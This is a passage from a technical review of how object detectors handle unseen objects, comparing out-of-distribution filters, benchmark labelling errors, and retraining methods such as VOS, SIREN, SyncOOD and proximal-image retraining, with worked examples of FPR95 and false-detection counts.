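Two other filters use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and need some extra training for each set of known classes. Görnhardt and colleagues quote an FPR95 of 22.2% on VOC and COCO for the better of the two, UNI-OOD. On OpenImages, its FPR95 was 14.3% for VOC and 3.7% for BDD100K, slightly lower than SAM3-O2D2's.

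SAM3-O2D2 added about 0.1 seconds per image to the detector's running time on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, compared with at least 0.48 seconds for RONIN. SAM3 takes 63 milliseconds to encode the image, then 36 milliseconds to search for one class or 53 to search for three. It doesn't need to run when the detector returns no boxes. A camera that records 30 images a second allows only 33 milliseconds for each, so the filter could not check every image on that processor. PLUM needs no second model because it uses features that the detector already computes.

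### Boxes that never reach the filter

A filter can only reject boxes that the detector has already accepted, so even a perfect filter can't detect a zebra that has no box.

FPR95 and AUROC therefore measure the filter only on the boxes that a particular detector produces at a particular threshold. With VOC as the known classes, the KNN filter left 38% of Faster R-CNN's false detections on Wu and colleagues' far-OOD images and 40% of YOLOv10's. But Faster R-CNN had more false detections to begin with, so 501 of its 1,335 remained after filtering, compared with 174 of YOLOv10's 440.

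## How reliable are the benchmarks behind these comparisons?

Most published FPR95 and AUROC figures for OOD filters come from the benchmark that Du, Wang and colleagues introduced in *VOS* (2022). Its ID images come from the validation sets of VOC or BDD100K. Its OOD images are selected from COCO and OpenImages, and Du and colleagues report checking them by hand to make sure they showed no known class.

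Each box counts as known or unseen according to the image it comes from. This avoids labeling boxes individually, which would take a great deal of work, since the BDD100K detector alone returns more than 200,000. But the rule miscounts boxes when images are sorted incorrectly. A correct box on a person in an OOD picture counts as a false detection, and a "horse" box on a camel in a VOC picture counts as correct.

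Even small errors matter because the differences between methods are also small. The largest improvement over earlier methods that Du and colleagues report for VOS is 9.36 points of FPR95, on VOC and COCO. The VOS result had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across three training runs.

### Known objects in the OOD images

Wu and colleagues audited the 1,852 OpenImages pictures with a detector that recognises more than 500 classes. It found 220 known objects in 104 of them. These objects made up 12.75% of the detections for the VOC task and 13.77% for the BDD100K task. Removing the 104 images lowered FPR95 by 9.85 points for VOC and 5.58 points for BDD100K.

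A short calculation shows how such errors affect the result. Let m be the share of "unseen" boxes that really hold known objects, a the share of those boxes that the filter accepts, and F the FPR95 on truly unseen objects. Then:

measured FPR95 = m × a + (1 − m) × F

inflation = m × (a − F)

A filter set to keep 95% of known objects should accept about 95% of the mislabelled ones. With m = 13.77% and F = 55%, the inflation is 5.5 points, close to the BDD100K figure. The VOC figure of 9.85 points is harder to explain. With m = 12.75%, it would require an F of about 18%, but the best filter that Wu and colleagues tested on this pair of datasets scored 45%. The known objects alone may account for about six points. The 104 images probably also contained false boxes on other objects, which were removed along with the images.

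The formula also implies that this error hurts good filters most, because the inflation grows as F falls. The error narrows the gaps between filters but shouldn't change their ranking if they all accept the mislabelled objects at a similar rate. On BDD100K and OpenImages, even a perfect filter would have a measured FPR95 of about 13%. SAM3-O2D2, which checks labels with a large pretrained model, scored 3.3% there, so either mislabelled boxes were much rarer in that test or the filter wrongly rejected them.

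The audit also has errors. Its estimate is too low when the detector overlooks a known object and too high when it mistakes an unseen object for a known one. Montoya and colleagues checked the COCO and OpenImages pictures by eye and found 106 with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables and 4 with other VOC classes. Many of the table pictures have labels for the spoons, glasses and food but none for the table. Human inspection also leaves some cases open to judgment, such as whether a hand counts as a person.

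Wu and colleagues built two replacement sets of 1,000 images each, one near-OOD and one far-OOD. They prompted an open-vocabulary detector with the names of the known classes and discarded any image in which it detected a known class with a confidence of at least 0.25. This removes images with overlooked people and cars, but it may also remove the hardest test cases, such as a zebra that the detector labels "horse".

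### Unseen and unusual objects in the ID images

Errors in the ID images affect the cut-off. Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes on ID images, and three of them are "horse" boxes on camels that nobody labelled. The eight lowest familiarity scores are:

| Object | Camel | Camel | Camel | Horse | Horse | Horse | Horse | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

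All 100 boxes count as known, so a filter that keeps 95% of them can reject five. It rejects the three camels and two horses, which puts the cut-off at 0.42. If the experimenter had labelled the camels as unseen, 97 boxes would count as known, the filter could reject four horses, and the cut-off would rise to 0.55.

Suppose ten boxes on OOD images score 0.91, 0.80, 0.66, 0.58, 0.52, 0.50, 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.12. Seven pass the first cut-off and four pass the second, so including the camels raises the FPR95 from 40% to 70%. The filter correctly rejected the camels, but they took up three of the five rejections allowed. A worse filter that gave the camels high scores would have avoided this increase.

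Wu and colleagues estimate, again with a pretrained detector, that 8.7% of the VOC test images and 16.5% of the BDD100K ones contain unseen objects. In VOC, they counted 746 unseen objects and 12,648 known ones, so 5.6% of the total were unseen. If a detector boxed every unseen object and a filter ranked those boxes last, the boxes would use up the entire 5% allowance. Detectors label only some unseen objects, so the real effect must be smaller. The researchers did not measure it because that would have required checking nearly 20,000 predictions on VOC and 200,000 on BDD100K.

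Unusual known objects, such as the oddly shaped birds in VOC, lower the cut-off in the same way. On VOC and OpenImages, removing these outliers helped KNN and BAM the most, but lowered FPR95 by only four points for MSP and by less than 0.1 points for energy.

Removing outliers, such as an odd-looking bird, makes the test easier, while relabelling a camel corrects a mistake in it. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting results with and without outliers, but their counts of false detections after filtering match the version without them. For a retrained YOLO model on near-OOD images, 134 of 326 false detections remained, or 41.1%, which is the same as the FPR95 without outliers. With outliers included, the FPR95 was 56.8%, which would leave 185 false detections.

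### Telling the datasets apart instead of the objects

The benchmark's ID and OOD images come from different collections, which can differ in cameras, scenery and image processing. Even with perfect labels, a filter could therefore do well by detecting a change of dataset. Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023), in *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, argue that existing benchmarks largely measure this ability. They add that the ID test images usually come from the same dataset as the detector's training images, which makes known objects look even more familiar.

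They therefore drew both known and unseen test objects from a single collection, different from the training one, and found that existing methods did much worse. This changed two things at once, so the drop could come from the shared source or from taking the known objects from a different collection than the training data. In Lee and colleagues' summary of the result, VOS largely loses its advantage when both kinds of object come from COCO.

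In one of two checks they devised, Lee and colleagues paired each detection with a second box of the same size, placed at random in the same image where it overlapped no detection. They then tested how well filters could tell the background boxes in ID images from those in OOD images. A filter that responds only to objects should do no better than chance, an AUROC of 50%. PLUM, their own filter, reached 73.5% on VOC and OpenImages but stayed within 6 points of 50% on the other three pairs of datasets. SAFE, the small network trained on distorted images, was 21 to 44 points away from 50%.

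These figures may overstate the shortcut. The placement rule excludes regions with a detection, but a detector often misses unseen objects. Some "background" boxes on OOD images may therefore contain such objects, and a good filter should flag those boxes as unfamiliar.

The second check avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues replaced the VOC detections with detections of the same classes in COCO photographs, and compared them with the COCO images of unseen objects. SAFE's AUROC fell by 28.4 points, which would take it from its benchmark score of 78.6% on VOC and COCO to about chance. PLUM's changed by only 0.6 points. Much of SAFE's success on this pair thus seems to come from differences between VOC and COCO photographs. The check did not cover OpenImages, where PLUM's background result was worst.

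VOS changed by only 0.1 points in this check, while energy, the score it builds on, fell by 1.2. VOS therefore kept its advantage over energy, contrary to what Caldarella and colleagues found. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, though it may matter that Lee and colleagues used only known-class boxes that matched a correctly labelled object.

### How rankings change in FindMeIfYouCan

Montoya and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark as FindMeIfYouCan, with 7,767 hand-checked images split into near-OOD and far-OOD sets for VOC detectors and "farther" sets for BDD100K detectors. They called the last sets "farther" because their images are even less similar to driving scenes, as measured by CLIP, than the far-OOD images are to VOC. Comparisons between "far" and "farther" results need care because the detector and its known classes change along with the distance.

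Besides the share of unseen objects that end up with a known label, they used the annotated boxes to compute three further measures:

- **Unknown recall** is the share of annotated unseen objects that the system boxes and marks "unknown".
- **Unknown precision** is the share of "unknown" boxes that match an annotated unseen object.
- **Unknown average precision** combines recall and precision over all cut-offs.

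These measures can reverse the ranking that FPR95 gives. For the energy score on Faster R-CNN with COCO images, FPR95 was 45.5% on near-OOD objects and 56.2% on far-OOD ones, which suggests that near objects are easier to reject. After filtering, however, 16.0% of the near objects still had a known label, compared with 9.8% of the far ones. The filter rejected a larger share of the boxes on near objects, but the detector had put boxes on many more near objects before filtering.

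Unknown recall, averaged over detectors, was only about 14% on near objects. On "farther" objects, it was about 9% for filters that use internal features and 3% for most others.

The ranking of filters depends heavily on the detector. This table gives FPR95 in percent, with COCO as the source of unseen objects. GEN is a score based on how evenly the class probabilities are spread.

| Score | Faster R-CNN, VOC, near | RT-DETR, VOC, near | Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | RT-DETR, BDD100K |
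|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.3 | 21.7 | 77.7 | 60.9 |
| Energy | 45.5 | 97.7 | 64.4 | 97.4 |
| GEN | 44.8 | 97.7 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 95.9 | 10.8 | 48.8 | 5.0 |

On VOC, GEN is the best of the four filters when the detector is Faster R-CNN but is tied for worst when it is RT-DETR, while Mahalanobis goes from worst to best. RT-DETR's earlier training on COCO may help Mahalanobis on VOC, but Mahalanobis also beats GEN on near-OOD images from OpenImages, at 32.6% against 96.0% (lower is better). A filter's result on one detector is therefore weak evidence of how well it works in general.

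### Which unseen objects should count?

Measuring recall and precision on unknown objects requires a list of those objects in each image. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* argues that no one can make such a list if an unknown object can belong to any class. An image classifier only has to decide whether an image belongs to a known class, but a detector must also decide which regions to box. Without a settled definition of an object, an "unknown" box on a car's headlight could therefore be right or wrong.

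Montoya and colleagues acknowledge a practical form of this problem. If a system correctly marks an unseen object that nobody annotated, the box counts as an error in the unknown-precision score. They keep AUROC and FPR95 partly for this reason.

The lack of a definition of "object" undermines any claim about how many of the unseen objects a system has found. It matters less for counting hallucinated detections, because a "person" label on a headlight is wrong whether or not a headlight is an object.

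*Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* proposes limiting unknown objects to the same broader category, or *super-class*, as the known ones. If the known classes are some animal species, the detector should report every other animal as unknown and ignore anything that isn't an animal. Evaluators can then compute average precision for unknown objects in the usual way.

The researchers compared three specialised methods with a simple rule, using animals, vehicles, bird species and traffic signs. The rule marks a box "unknown" if its top class score is not much higher than the second. On animals, Faster R-CNN with this rule reached an unknown average precision of 34.2, compared with 33.0 for OpenDet, 15.6 for ORE and 6.1 for VOS. OpenDet did better than the rule on birds and traffic signs, but reached only 9.9 on the signs.

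The comparison may be somewhat unfair to VOS, which has no score of its own for ranking unknown detections, so the researchers used its energy value instead. They also used different settings of the simple rule for different datasets. Still, the results suggest that the specialised methods are well regarded partly because of the measures earlier studies used.

Ammar and colleagues extended the idea to several super-classes. Their OpenImagesRoad benchmark has 228,153 road images, with 50 known and 113 unknown classes. The unknown classes are the rarer ones in each super-class. Images with unknown classes appear only in validation and testing, so the detector cannot learn to treat those objects as background, the way it can with unlabelled objects in VOC.

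Super-classes make the scoring clear but narrow what the benchmark tests. A mattress on the road may belong to none of them, so a system would lose no points for ignoring it, though labeling it a "car" would still count as a false detection.

### Why FPR95 and counts of false detections can disagree

FPR95 doesn't account for how many boxes a detector returns, so it can rank two systems in the opposite order from a count of false detections. If a detector has 1,000 false detections and an FPR95 of 40%, 400 of them pass the filter. If another has 200 and an FPR95 of 70%, only 140 pass, so it makes far fewer errors despite its worse FPR95. Retraining can cause this if it removes the false detections that the filter would easily reject and leaves the harder ones. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, retraining raised the share of false detections that passed the filter from 52% to 60%, but the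 number that passed fell from 363 to 80.

On the near-OOD COCO images, VOS with the energy score had a slightly lower FPR95 than ordinary Faster R-CNN (44.6% against 45.5%) and an AUROC 3.5 points higher. Yet Montoya and colleagues found that more of the unseen objects kept a known label with VOS, 20.5% compared with 16.0% without it. One reason is that the VOS detector put well-fitting boxes on about half of these objects, while the ordinary detector did so on about 45%.

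The number of unknown objects a detector mislabels varies with the confidence threshold, and the ranking of methods can vary too. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* plotted this number over a range of thresholds, and the order of the methods changed.

The "95%" in FPR95 refers to the boxes a detector returns, not to the objects in the images, so two systems compared on this metric can still differ in how well they detect known objects. If one detector finds 90 of 100 horses and another finds 50, a filter that keeps 95% of each detector's horse boxes leaves about 86 horses for the first and 48 for the second.

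## Can retraining teach a detector to treat unseen objects as background?

An OOD filter checks a box only after it has passed the detector's confidence threshold. Retraining is meant to prevent the false box by lowering the detector's scores on unseen objects below that threshold. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained YOLOv10 further on photographs of objects that resemble the known classes, and treated all of those objects as background. The study by Wu and colleagues discussed in earlier sections is the same team's extended version of this work. It adds Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR and tests which parts of the method matter.

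### Choosing what to call background

The team calls the extra photographs *proximal OOD images*. Their classes must not be on the known list, but each should look like a known class or be related to one in meaning. The same class may serve several known ones, since an animal that resembles a cat often resembles a dog too.

The photographs come from Caltech 256, where most pictures show one main object. A language model suggested suitable categories, and the researchers checked them and collected about 2,000 images. A pretrained vision model then removed every picture that contained a known object. Without this step, a car in the corner of a proximal image would count as background, and the detector would learn to ignore cars.

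### What the new loss term does

Retraining uses the original training images together with the proximal ones:

classification loss = loss on original images + λ × loss on proximal images

The weight λ controls how much the proximal images contribute to the loss. Every class score at every location in those images has a target of zero, so training most heavily penalizes confident false labels, such as a "pedestrian" score of 0.90 on a gorilla.

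The loss now has a term for the unseen objects in the 2,000 photographs. To check whether the lower scores carry over to other unseen objects, the team tested on different classes from those in the proximal images.

He et al. describe the method as suppressing objectness, but in YOLOv10 it lowers the class scores. The network keeps the same layers and runs at the same speed.

Retraining lasted 20 epochs, or passes through the data. On BDD100K, false detections dropped sharply in the first epoch and settled at about a fifth of the original number. mAP dipped and then recovered, which the team attributes to the detector adjusting to harder backgrounds.

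The same procedure worked for RT-DETR, but Faster R-CNN needed changes. Faster R-CNN discards any box whose highest score is for background, so retraining is meant to raise the background score on unseen objects. Wu and colleagues froze the feature-extraction layers and retrained only the region proposal network and the second stage. They also weighted errors on proximal images ten times as heavily as errors on the original images.

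### How many false detections remain

The table gives the number of false detections on the team's near-OOD and far-OOD images, about 1,000 of each. The filter is KNN.

| Detector and known classes | Test images | Original | With filter | Retrained | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, BDD100K | Near | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| | Far | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |
| YOLOv10, VOC | Near | 991 | 424 | 364 | 195 |
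| | Far | 431 | 176 | 140 | 87 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | Near | 2,576 | 1,302 | 394 | 207 |
| | Far | 1,634 | 813 | 242 | 167 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | Near | 2,150 | 1,332 | 1,201 | 710 |
| | Far | 1,335 | 501 | 596 | 253 |
| RT-DETR, BDD100K | Near | 3,145 | 1,952 | 967 | 525 |
| | Far | 1,220 | 708 | 426 | 240 |
| RT-DETR, VOC | Near | 2,311 | 1,643 | 964 | 386 |
| | Far | 1,589 | 1,001 | 966 | 470 |

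The YOLOv10 counts for VOC come from He and colleagues, who assembled their test images somewhat differently, so the counts differ slightly from the figures quoted earlier from the extended version.

Retraining removed 65% to 87% of the false detections from the driving detectors and 39% to 68% of those from the VOC detectors. It left fewer false detections than the filter did in eleven of the twelve rows, all except Faster R-CNN on far-OOD images with VOC as the known classes. Retraining and the filter together left 7% to 33% of the original number.

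The extended paper's tables of filter results on retrained detectors mistakenly give the same fourteen FPR95 values for Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR on BDD100K. The counts show that these values belong to RT-DETR. The KNN value for near-OOD images is 54.29%, and 54.29% of RT-DETR's 967 false detections is 525, the count in the table above. For Faster R-CNN, the counts imply 52.5% on near-OOD images and 69.0% on far-OOD ones. The KNN counts are therefore still usable, but the paper has no valid comparison of KNN with other filters on the retrained Faster R-CNN driving model.

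Retraining seems to reduce accuracy on known classes only slightly. For YOLOv10 on BDD100K, mAP fell from 26.3 to 25.6 after retraining. He and colleagues report a decrease of about 1% for the version they selected. They seem to have selected it while watching the counts on the same test images, so the result may be slightly too favourable.

### Is it a higher threshold in disguise?

During retraining, the YOLOv10 model's average confidence on near-OOD images fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and its false detections fell from roughly 700 to 200. In a photograph of sheep, most of the boxes, which had scored up to 0.78, disappeared within four epochs, and the few that remained scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Wu and colleagues see this fall in confidence as a central reason the method works.

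The team kept the threshold at 0.25 throughout. If retraining also lowered the scores of known objects by a similar amount, the retrained detector would behave like the original one with a higher threshold, which can be set without retraining.

Converting the scores to logits gives an estimate of how large the effect could be. A confidence of 0.46 corresponds to a logit of −0.16, and 0.29 to −0.90. If retraining lowered every logit by this difference of 0.74, a threshold of 0.25 on the retrained detector would accept the same boxes as a threshold of 0.41 on the original. This is only an illustration, because the two averages cover different sets of boxes and the logits need not all fall by the same amount.

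The small change in mAP doesn't rule this out, because a uniform fall in the logits leaves the order of the boxes unchanged. A detector could therefore keep its mAP while finding noticeably fewer pedestrians at a threshold of 0.25.

A fair comparison would adjust the thresholds until both detectors found the same share of known objects. In an invented example, the original detector finds 700 of 1,000 known objects and makes 700 false detections, while the retrained one finds 640 and makes 133, a reduction of 567. Raising the original's threshold until it also finds 640 might cut its false detections from 700 to 350. In that case, 350 of the 567 fewer false detections, or 62%, could have been achieved without retraining.

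Neither version of the study makes this comparison. The columns of the table above aren't matched either, because the filter's cut-off discards about 5% of known-class detections and the loss from retraining at the fixed threshold is unknown.

Some evidence suggests that retraining does more than shift the threshold. If it only shifted the threshold, a retrained model with fewer false detections than another on one set of images would not have more on the other set. But the retrained YOLOv10 model in the table made 133 near-OOD and 85 far-OOD false detections, while another, retrained with fewer original images, made 170 and 63. These differences are small enough that chance may have contributed. Saliency maps also show the retrained model's activity concentrated more on the object and less on its surroundings, but these are selected pictures of known objects.

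Many of the false detections that disappear after retraining may still score just below the 0.25 threshold. If the average of 0.29 covers only boxes above the threshold, at least 60% of the remaining false detections must score below 0.35, or the average would be higher. With so many just above the threshold, there may be many more just below it, and a user who lowered it to recover missed pedestrians could bring a good number of them back.

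### Unfamiliar objects or unfamiliar photographs?

The driving detectors' results may have another explanation. These detectors were originally trained on images from cameras in cars, while the proximal images and the OOD test images are ordinary photographs from Caltech 256 and OpenImages. A detector could learn to lower its scores on anything that doesn't look like a road scene viewed from a car. This would reduce false detections in the test without teaching the detector to tell a gorilla from a pedestrian. Measuring mAP on BDD100K would not reveal the problem, because every image in that evaluation comes from a camera in a car.

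This shortcut is less useful for the VOC detectors, which learned their known classes from everyday photographs. Their reductions are smaller, as we would expect if the shortcut accounted for part of the gain. But VOC's classes also include more animals and household objects, so the unseen objects may be harder to reject.

To compare different proximal images, Wu and colleagues retrained the BDD100K model with 500 proximal images and the 2,000 original training images on which the detector had made the most errors. They chose the proximal categories in five ways. In one, the language model recommended them. In the other four, they used CLIP to find the categories closest to or farthest from each known class, by name or by appearance.

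| Proximal categories | mAP | Near-OOD false detections | Far-OOD false detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original detector) | 26.3 | 770 | 574 |
| Language model's choice | 25.1 | 219 | 93 |
| Closest by name | 24.6 | 143 | 60 |
| Farthest by name | 25.2 | 226 | 108 |
| Closest by appearance | 25.0 | 233 | 89 |
| Farthest by appearance | 25.3 | 239 | 132 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that closer categories reduce false detections more but slightly lower mAP. For near-OOD objects, this conclusion rests on one table row. Categories closest by name did clearly better than the rest, but closeness by appearance made almost no difference (233 false detections against 239). Even the farthest categories removed about 70% of the near-OOD false detections. Resemblance to the known classes may therefore matter less than the name "proximal" suggests, unless the farthest categories were still fairly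 similar to the known ones.

Across the five choices of categories, a lower far-OOD count always comes with a lower mAP. The choice therefore seems mainly to determine how strongly retraining suppresses detections, and stronger suppression further reduces accuracy on known classes.

The original detector's counts in this table, 770 and 574, differ from the 701 and 666 in the main results. A different threshold would have moved both counts in the same direction, but one is higher here and the other is lower, so either the model or the test images must have changed. This has little effect on the size of the reduction. The language model's choice removed 72% of the 770 near-OOD false detections, and the reduction would still be 69% if measured against 701. But the discrepancy makes small differences between the two sets of results unreliable, and it leaves some doubt about the drop in mAP, because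 the original detector's 26.3 comes from the same row.

Two further tests changed the data sources. With about 2,000 proximal images from Caltech 256 and all the original training images, the counts were 133 and 85 and mAP was 25.6. With only the 2,000 error-prone original images, the counts were 170 and 63 and mAP was 24.9. When the same proximal categories came from Objects365, a large detection dataset, instead of Caltech 256, the counts fell to 118 and 55 and mAP fell to 24.3. The method therefore doesn't depend on Caltech 256, but Objects365 also contains ordinary photographs, so this result doesn't rule out the shortcut.

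Running the retrained driving detector on OpenImages photographs of cars and pedestrians would test for the shortcut directly. If it missed many more cars and pedestrians than the original detector did, it would have learned to suppress detections based on the type of photograph.

### Correcting one known mistake

Sometimes engineers discover a specific error after deployment, such as a driving detector that labels horses "pedestrian". Wu and colleagues tested whether retraining on a few pictures of the mislabeled animal could correct it. They collected about 1,000 OpenImages photographs each of horses, monkeys and cattle, retrained the BDD100K detector with 100 per animal as background, and tested it on the other 900.

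False pedestrian detections on the horse photographs fell from more than 1,000 to about 300, and those on monkeys and cattle also fell by more than 70%. They almost disappeared on the training photographs, but on the others they stopped decreasing after about 15 epochs. This suggests the detector had partly memorized individual photographs instead of learning to treat the animals as background.

A second experiment varied the number of horse pictures used in retraining from 0 to 256 and tested the detector on 1,500 others. False detections fell by more than 60% with 64 pictures and by more than 80% with 200, after which adding pictures helped little.

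This correction takes little effort, but a horse is no longer an unknown unknown once the detector has trained on horses as background, so the result gives little evidence about animals that nobody has thought of. The photographs also contained no known objects, so the test could not show whether the detector still finds a person standing next to a horse or riding one. A detector that learned to return nothing in a picture of a paddock would do well in this test. Counting how many riders the retrained detector still finds would show whether the correction is safe.

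### VOS: invented points in feature space

Earlier retraining methods mostly left the detector's own scores alone and tried to sharpen a separate one. VOS, the method of Du and colleagues, needs no pictures of unseen objects. It invents points in the space of the detector's internal features and trains a score to reject them:

1. It collects the feature vectors of training objects and fits a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, to each known class. Each class has its own average, and all share one covariance matrix.
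2. It draws 10,000 random points from each class's distribution and keeps the least likely one as a *virtual outlier*.
3. A small added network converts the energy score into a probability that an object is known.
4. An extra loss term pushes this probability towards 1 for real training objects and towards 0 for the virtual outliers.

The virtual outliers lie close to the known classes because almost all points drawn from a Gaussian with 1,024 features lie at about the same distance from its centre. The most extreme of 10,000 points is only about 8% farther out than a typical one, whereas with a single feature it would be nearly four standard deviations from the average. VOS therefore trains its score on a thin shell around each class. A zebra's features might lie in that shell, well outside it, or inside the horse cluster, where VOS is not trained to reject them.

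The extra loss starts only two thirds of the way through training, because the features need to separate the classes before a Gaussian can describe them. Du and colleagues gave this loss a weight of 0.1 and found that too high a weight worsened both the OOD score and mAP.

With VOC as the known classes and COCO as the source of unseen objects, FPR95 fell from 56.9% for the ordinary energy score to 47.5% for VOS, while mAP barely changed, from 48.7 to 48.9. Du and colleagues also tried other sources of outliers in place of the invented points, which had given VOS an AUROC of 88.7%. Real photographs of unseen objects from OpenImages did slightly better, at 90.2%. Background regions from the training images did much worse, at 63% to 77%.

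A detector trained with VOS still draws boxes on unseen objects. On BDD100K, Du and colleagues report that it drew 25% more of them than the ordinary detector and rejected 63% more. Suppose the ordinary detector draws 100 such boxes and VOS draws 125. At the published FPR95 of 44.3% on COCO images, VOS accepts 55 and rejects 70. If 70 is 63% more than before, the ordinary detector rejected 43 and accepted 57. On these assumptions, the number of false detections that reach the user hardly changes, and most of the improvement in FPR95 comes from rejecting the additional boxes. The exact figures are uncertain because Du and colleagues don't say which images the two percentages refer to. But the result agrees with Montoya and colleagues' finding that VOS can improve FPR95 without reducing the number of unseen objects that end up with a known label.

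### SIREN: tighter clusters

VOS assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cluster. Du found that this assumption fails badly for Deformable DETR, whose features form irregular shapes. SIREN, which he and three colleagues published in 2022, trains the features to form compact clusters and uses no outliers.

SIREN adds a small network that turns each object's features into a point on the surface of a sphere, with 16 dimensions for VOC and 64 for BDD100K. Each class has a centre on the sphere. The probability that an object belongs to class c is proportional to:

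Z(κ_c) × exp(κ_c × cos θ_c)

Here θ_c is the angle between the object's point and the class centre, κ_c measures how tightly the class clusters, and Z is a scaling factor. Training learns a separate κ for each class. Suppose κ is 10 for both "horse" and "cow", and an object has a cosine of 0.9 with the horse centre and 0.5 with the cow centre. With only these two classes, its "horse" probability is 0.98. The extra loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so minimising it moves the points for horses towards the horse centre and away from the others.

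At test time, SIREN scores a box by its distance from the nearest training objects on the sphere, or by its probability under the closest class. This table compares it with other methods on Deformable DETR, with VOC as the known classes:

| Method | FPR95, COCO | FPR95, OpenImages | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN on ordinary features | 91.8% | 91.4% | 60.6 |
| VOS | 97.5% | 97.1% | 60.3 |
| SIREN with nearest-neighbour distance | 64.8% | 66.0% | 60.8 |

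On Deformable DETR, VOS does slightly worse than random scores would, which shows how much it relies on the shape of the feature clusters. SIREN does clearly better there but still accepts about two thirds of the false boxes. One reason may be that SIREN's loss, like the ordinary one, has no term for unseen objects such as zebras, so pulling all horses into a tight cluster may pull zebras in too. On Faster R-CNN, where the clusters suit VOS better, the two methods are about equal.

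Like VOS, SIREN improves a separate score. Its extra loss also trains the shared network, so the detector's own scores may change, but the method is not designed to lower them on unseen objects.

### Painting unseen objects into training images

Image generators offer another source of outliers. *Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) used a procedure called SyncOOD to edit the detector's training images. For each known class, the language model GPT-4 lists objects of similar size and use that aren't among the known classes, such as a mannequin or a scarecrow for "person". The image generator Stable Diffusion then paints one of them over a labelled object and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. SAM, a model that outlines objects, supplies a more accurate box for the new object.

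Some edits fail, so Liu and colleagues compare the detector's features for the new object with those for the original. They discard pairs that are too different, which often contain distorted pictures, and pairs that are almost identical, where the edit may have changed little. They then train a small classifier on the remaining objects to separate known from unknown boxes. SyncOOD is a post-hoc filter with better training examples, and it leaves the detector and its boxes, scores and mAP unchanged.

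On Faster R-CNN with VOC as the known classes, SyncOOD had an FPR95 of 36.4% on COCO and 13.3% on OpenImages. SAFE, which uses distorted images as outliers, had 50.9% and 23.6% on the same detector. Liu and colleagues removed every suggested object that matched a class in the test sets, so the classifier had not trained on the test classes by name. About 4,000 edited images were enough, and halving that number raised FPR95 by only about one point. SyncOOD extracts features the same way as SAFE and shows a similarly large gap between COCO and OpenImages, so differences between image collections may help it, as they seem to help SAFE.

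When Liu and colleagues generated new pictures of the same objects instead of painting them into existing scenes, FPR95 rose to 52.0% on COCO and 20.7% on OpenImages. They also found that changing part of the background altered the detector's features for an unchanged object. They argue that an unfamiliar background makes the outlier too easy to recognise, so the classifier learns less about the object. If this also applies to retraining the whole detector, road scenes with unfamiliar objects painted in should be better proximal images than Caltech 256 photographs. They would also remove the shortcut, since known and unseen objects would appear in the same kind of picture.

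### Teaching the detector an extra class

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) uses road scenes of this kind but gives the painted objects their own label. Its method, SynOE-OD, starts with 90 objects that ChatGPT listed as unusual in a street, from alligators to vacuum cleaners. Stable Diffusion paints them over known objects or onto empty road. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, then tightens each box and identifies cases where the generator painted nothing or produced another car. Of the 9,952 cars that the generator was supposed to replace, 1,307 were still cars afterward.

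The detector then trains on these images with one additional class, "OOD". Unlike SyncOOD, this changes the detector's own outputs, but it raises a score for unseen objects instead of lowering all their scores. On RoadObstacle, a set of real street images with objects on the road, a transformer detector trained only on known classes put boxes on 142 of 557 unseen objects. With the extra class, it found 474. On RoadAnomaly, a set of web photographs of unusual scenes, the number found fell from 445 to 419 of 731, while boxes that matched no unseen object fell from 6,772 to 1,222. Many of those 6,772 may have been correct boxes on cars and people, because the evaluation counted every box from the ordinary detector as a detection of an unseen object.

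Retraining lowered mAP on known classes by up to about two points. For one detector, mAP fell from 40.8 to 38.8. The largest drops were in rare classes that the generator had often painted over, such as bicycles (3.5 points) and trailers (3.2 points). Painting outliers into a quarter as many images kept most of the benefit and lowered mAP by 0.4 points.

Du and colleagues had less success with an extra class in VOS. When they gave the virtual outliers their own class, FPR95 on VOC and COCO rose from 47.5% to 65.3% and mAP fell from 48.9 to 47.0. A virtual outlier is an invented point in feature space with no image or box, so it can train only the last layer's classification. A painted penguin can also train the earlier layers to detect the object and place its box. That may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different detectors, images and measures.

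Ilyas and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence that training on unlabelled objects teaches a detector to ignore them. For 20 of the painted classes that also occur in the test sets, they either removed the painted objects from the training images or left them in unlabelled. Removing them barely changed average precision for unseen objects on RoadAnomaly, from 26.0 to 25.8, but leaving them unlabelled lowered it to 20.0. With Grounding DINO as the detector, the figures were 29.3 with labels, 28.4 with the objects removed and 20.1 with them unlabelled.

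Known and unseen objects appeared in the same road scenes in this experiment, so the detector could not use the type of photograph to tell them apart. The result supports the idea behind proximal retraining, but the experiment measured a fall in correct "OOD" boxes, not in false "car" or "pedestrian" labels. Repeating the experiment with an ordinary driving detector, and counting the known labels it puts on real objects in the road at equal recall, would test proximal retraining without the threshold problem or the photograph-type shortcut.

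## Should an unseen object be ignored or reported as unknown?

Proximal retraining trains a detector to return nothing for an unseen object, while SynOE-OD adds a class so that the detector draws a box around the object and labels it "OOD". Both are better than a false "horse" label, but they suit different uses. A program that counts horses in wildlife photographs doesn't need to report a zebra, but a vehicle that ignores a fallen load may hit it.

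The reasons for ignoring unseen objects are mostly practical. The detector's builders don't have to decide whether a tyre or a headlight counts as an object, and users don't have to check extra boxes labelled "unknown". Those boxes are often wrong. In the three detectors that DualMem tested, under 10% of them were on unseen objects.

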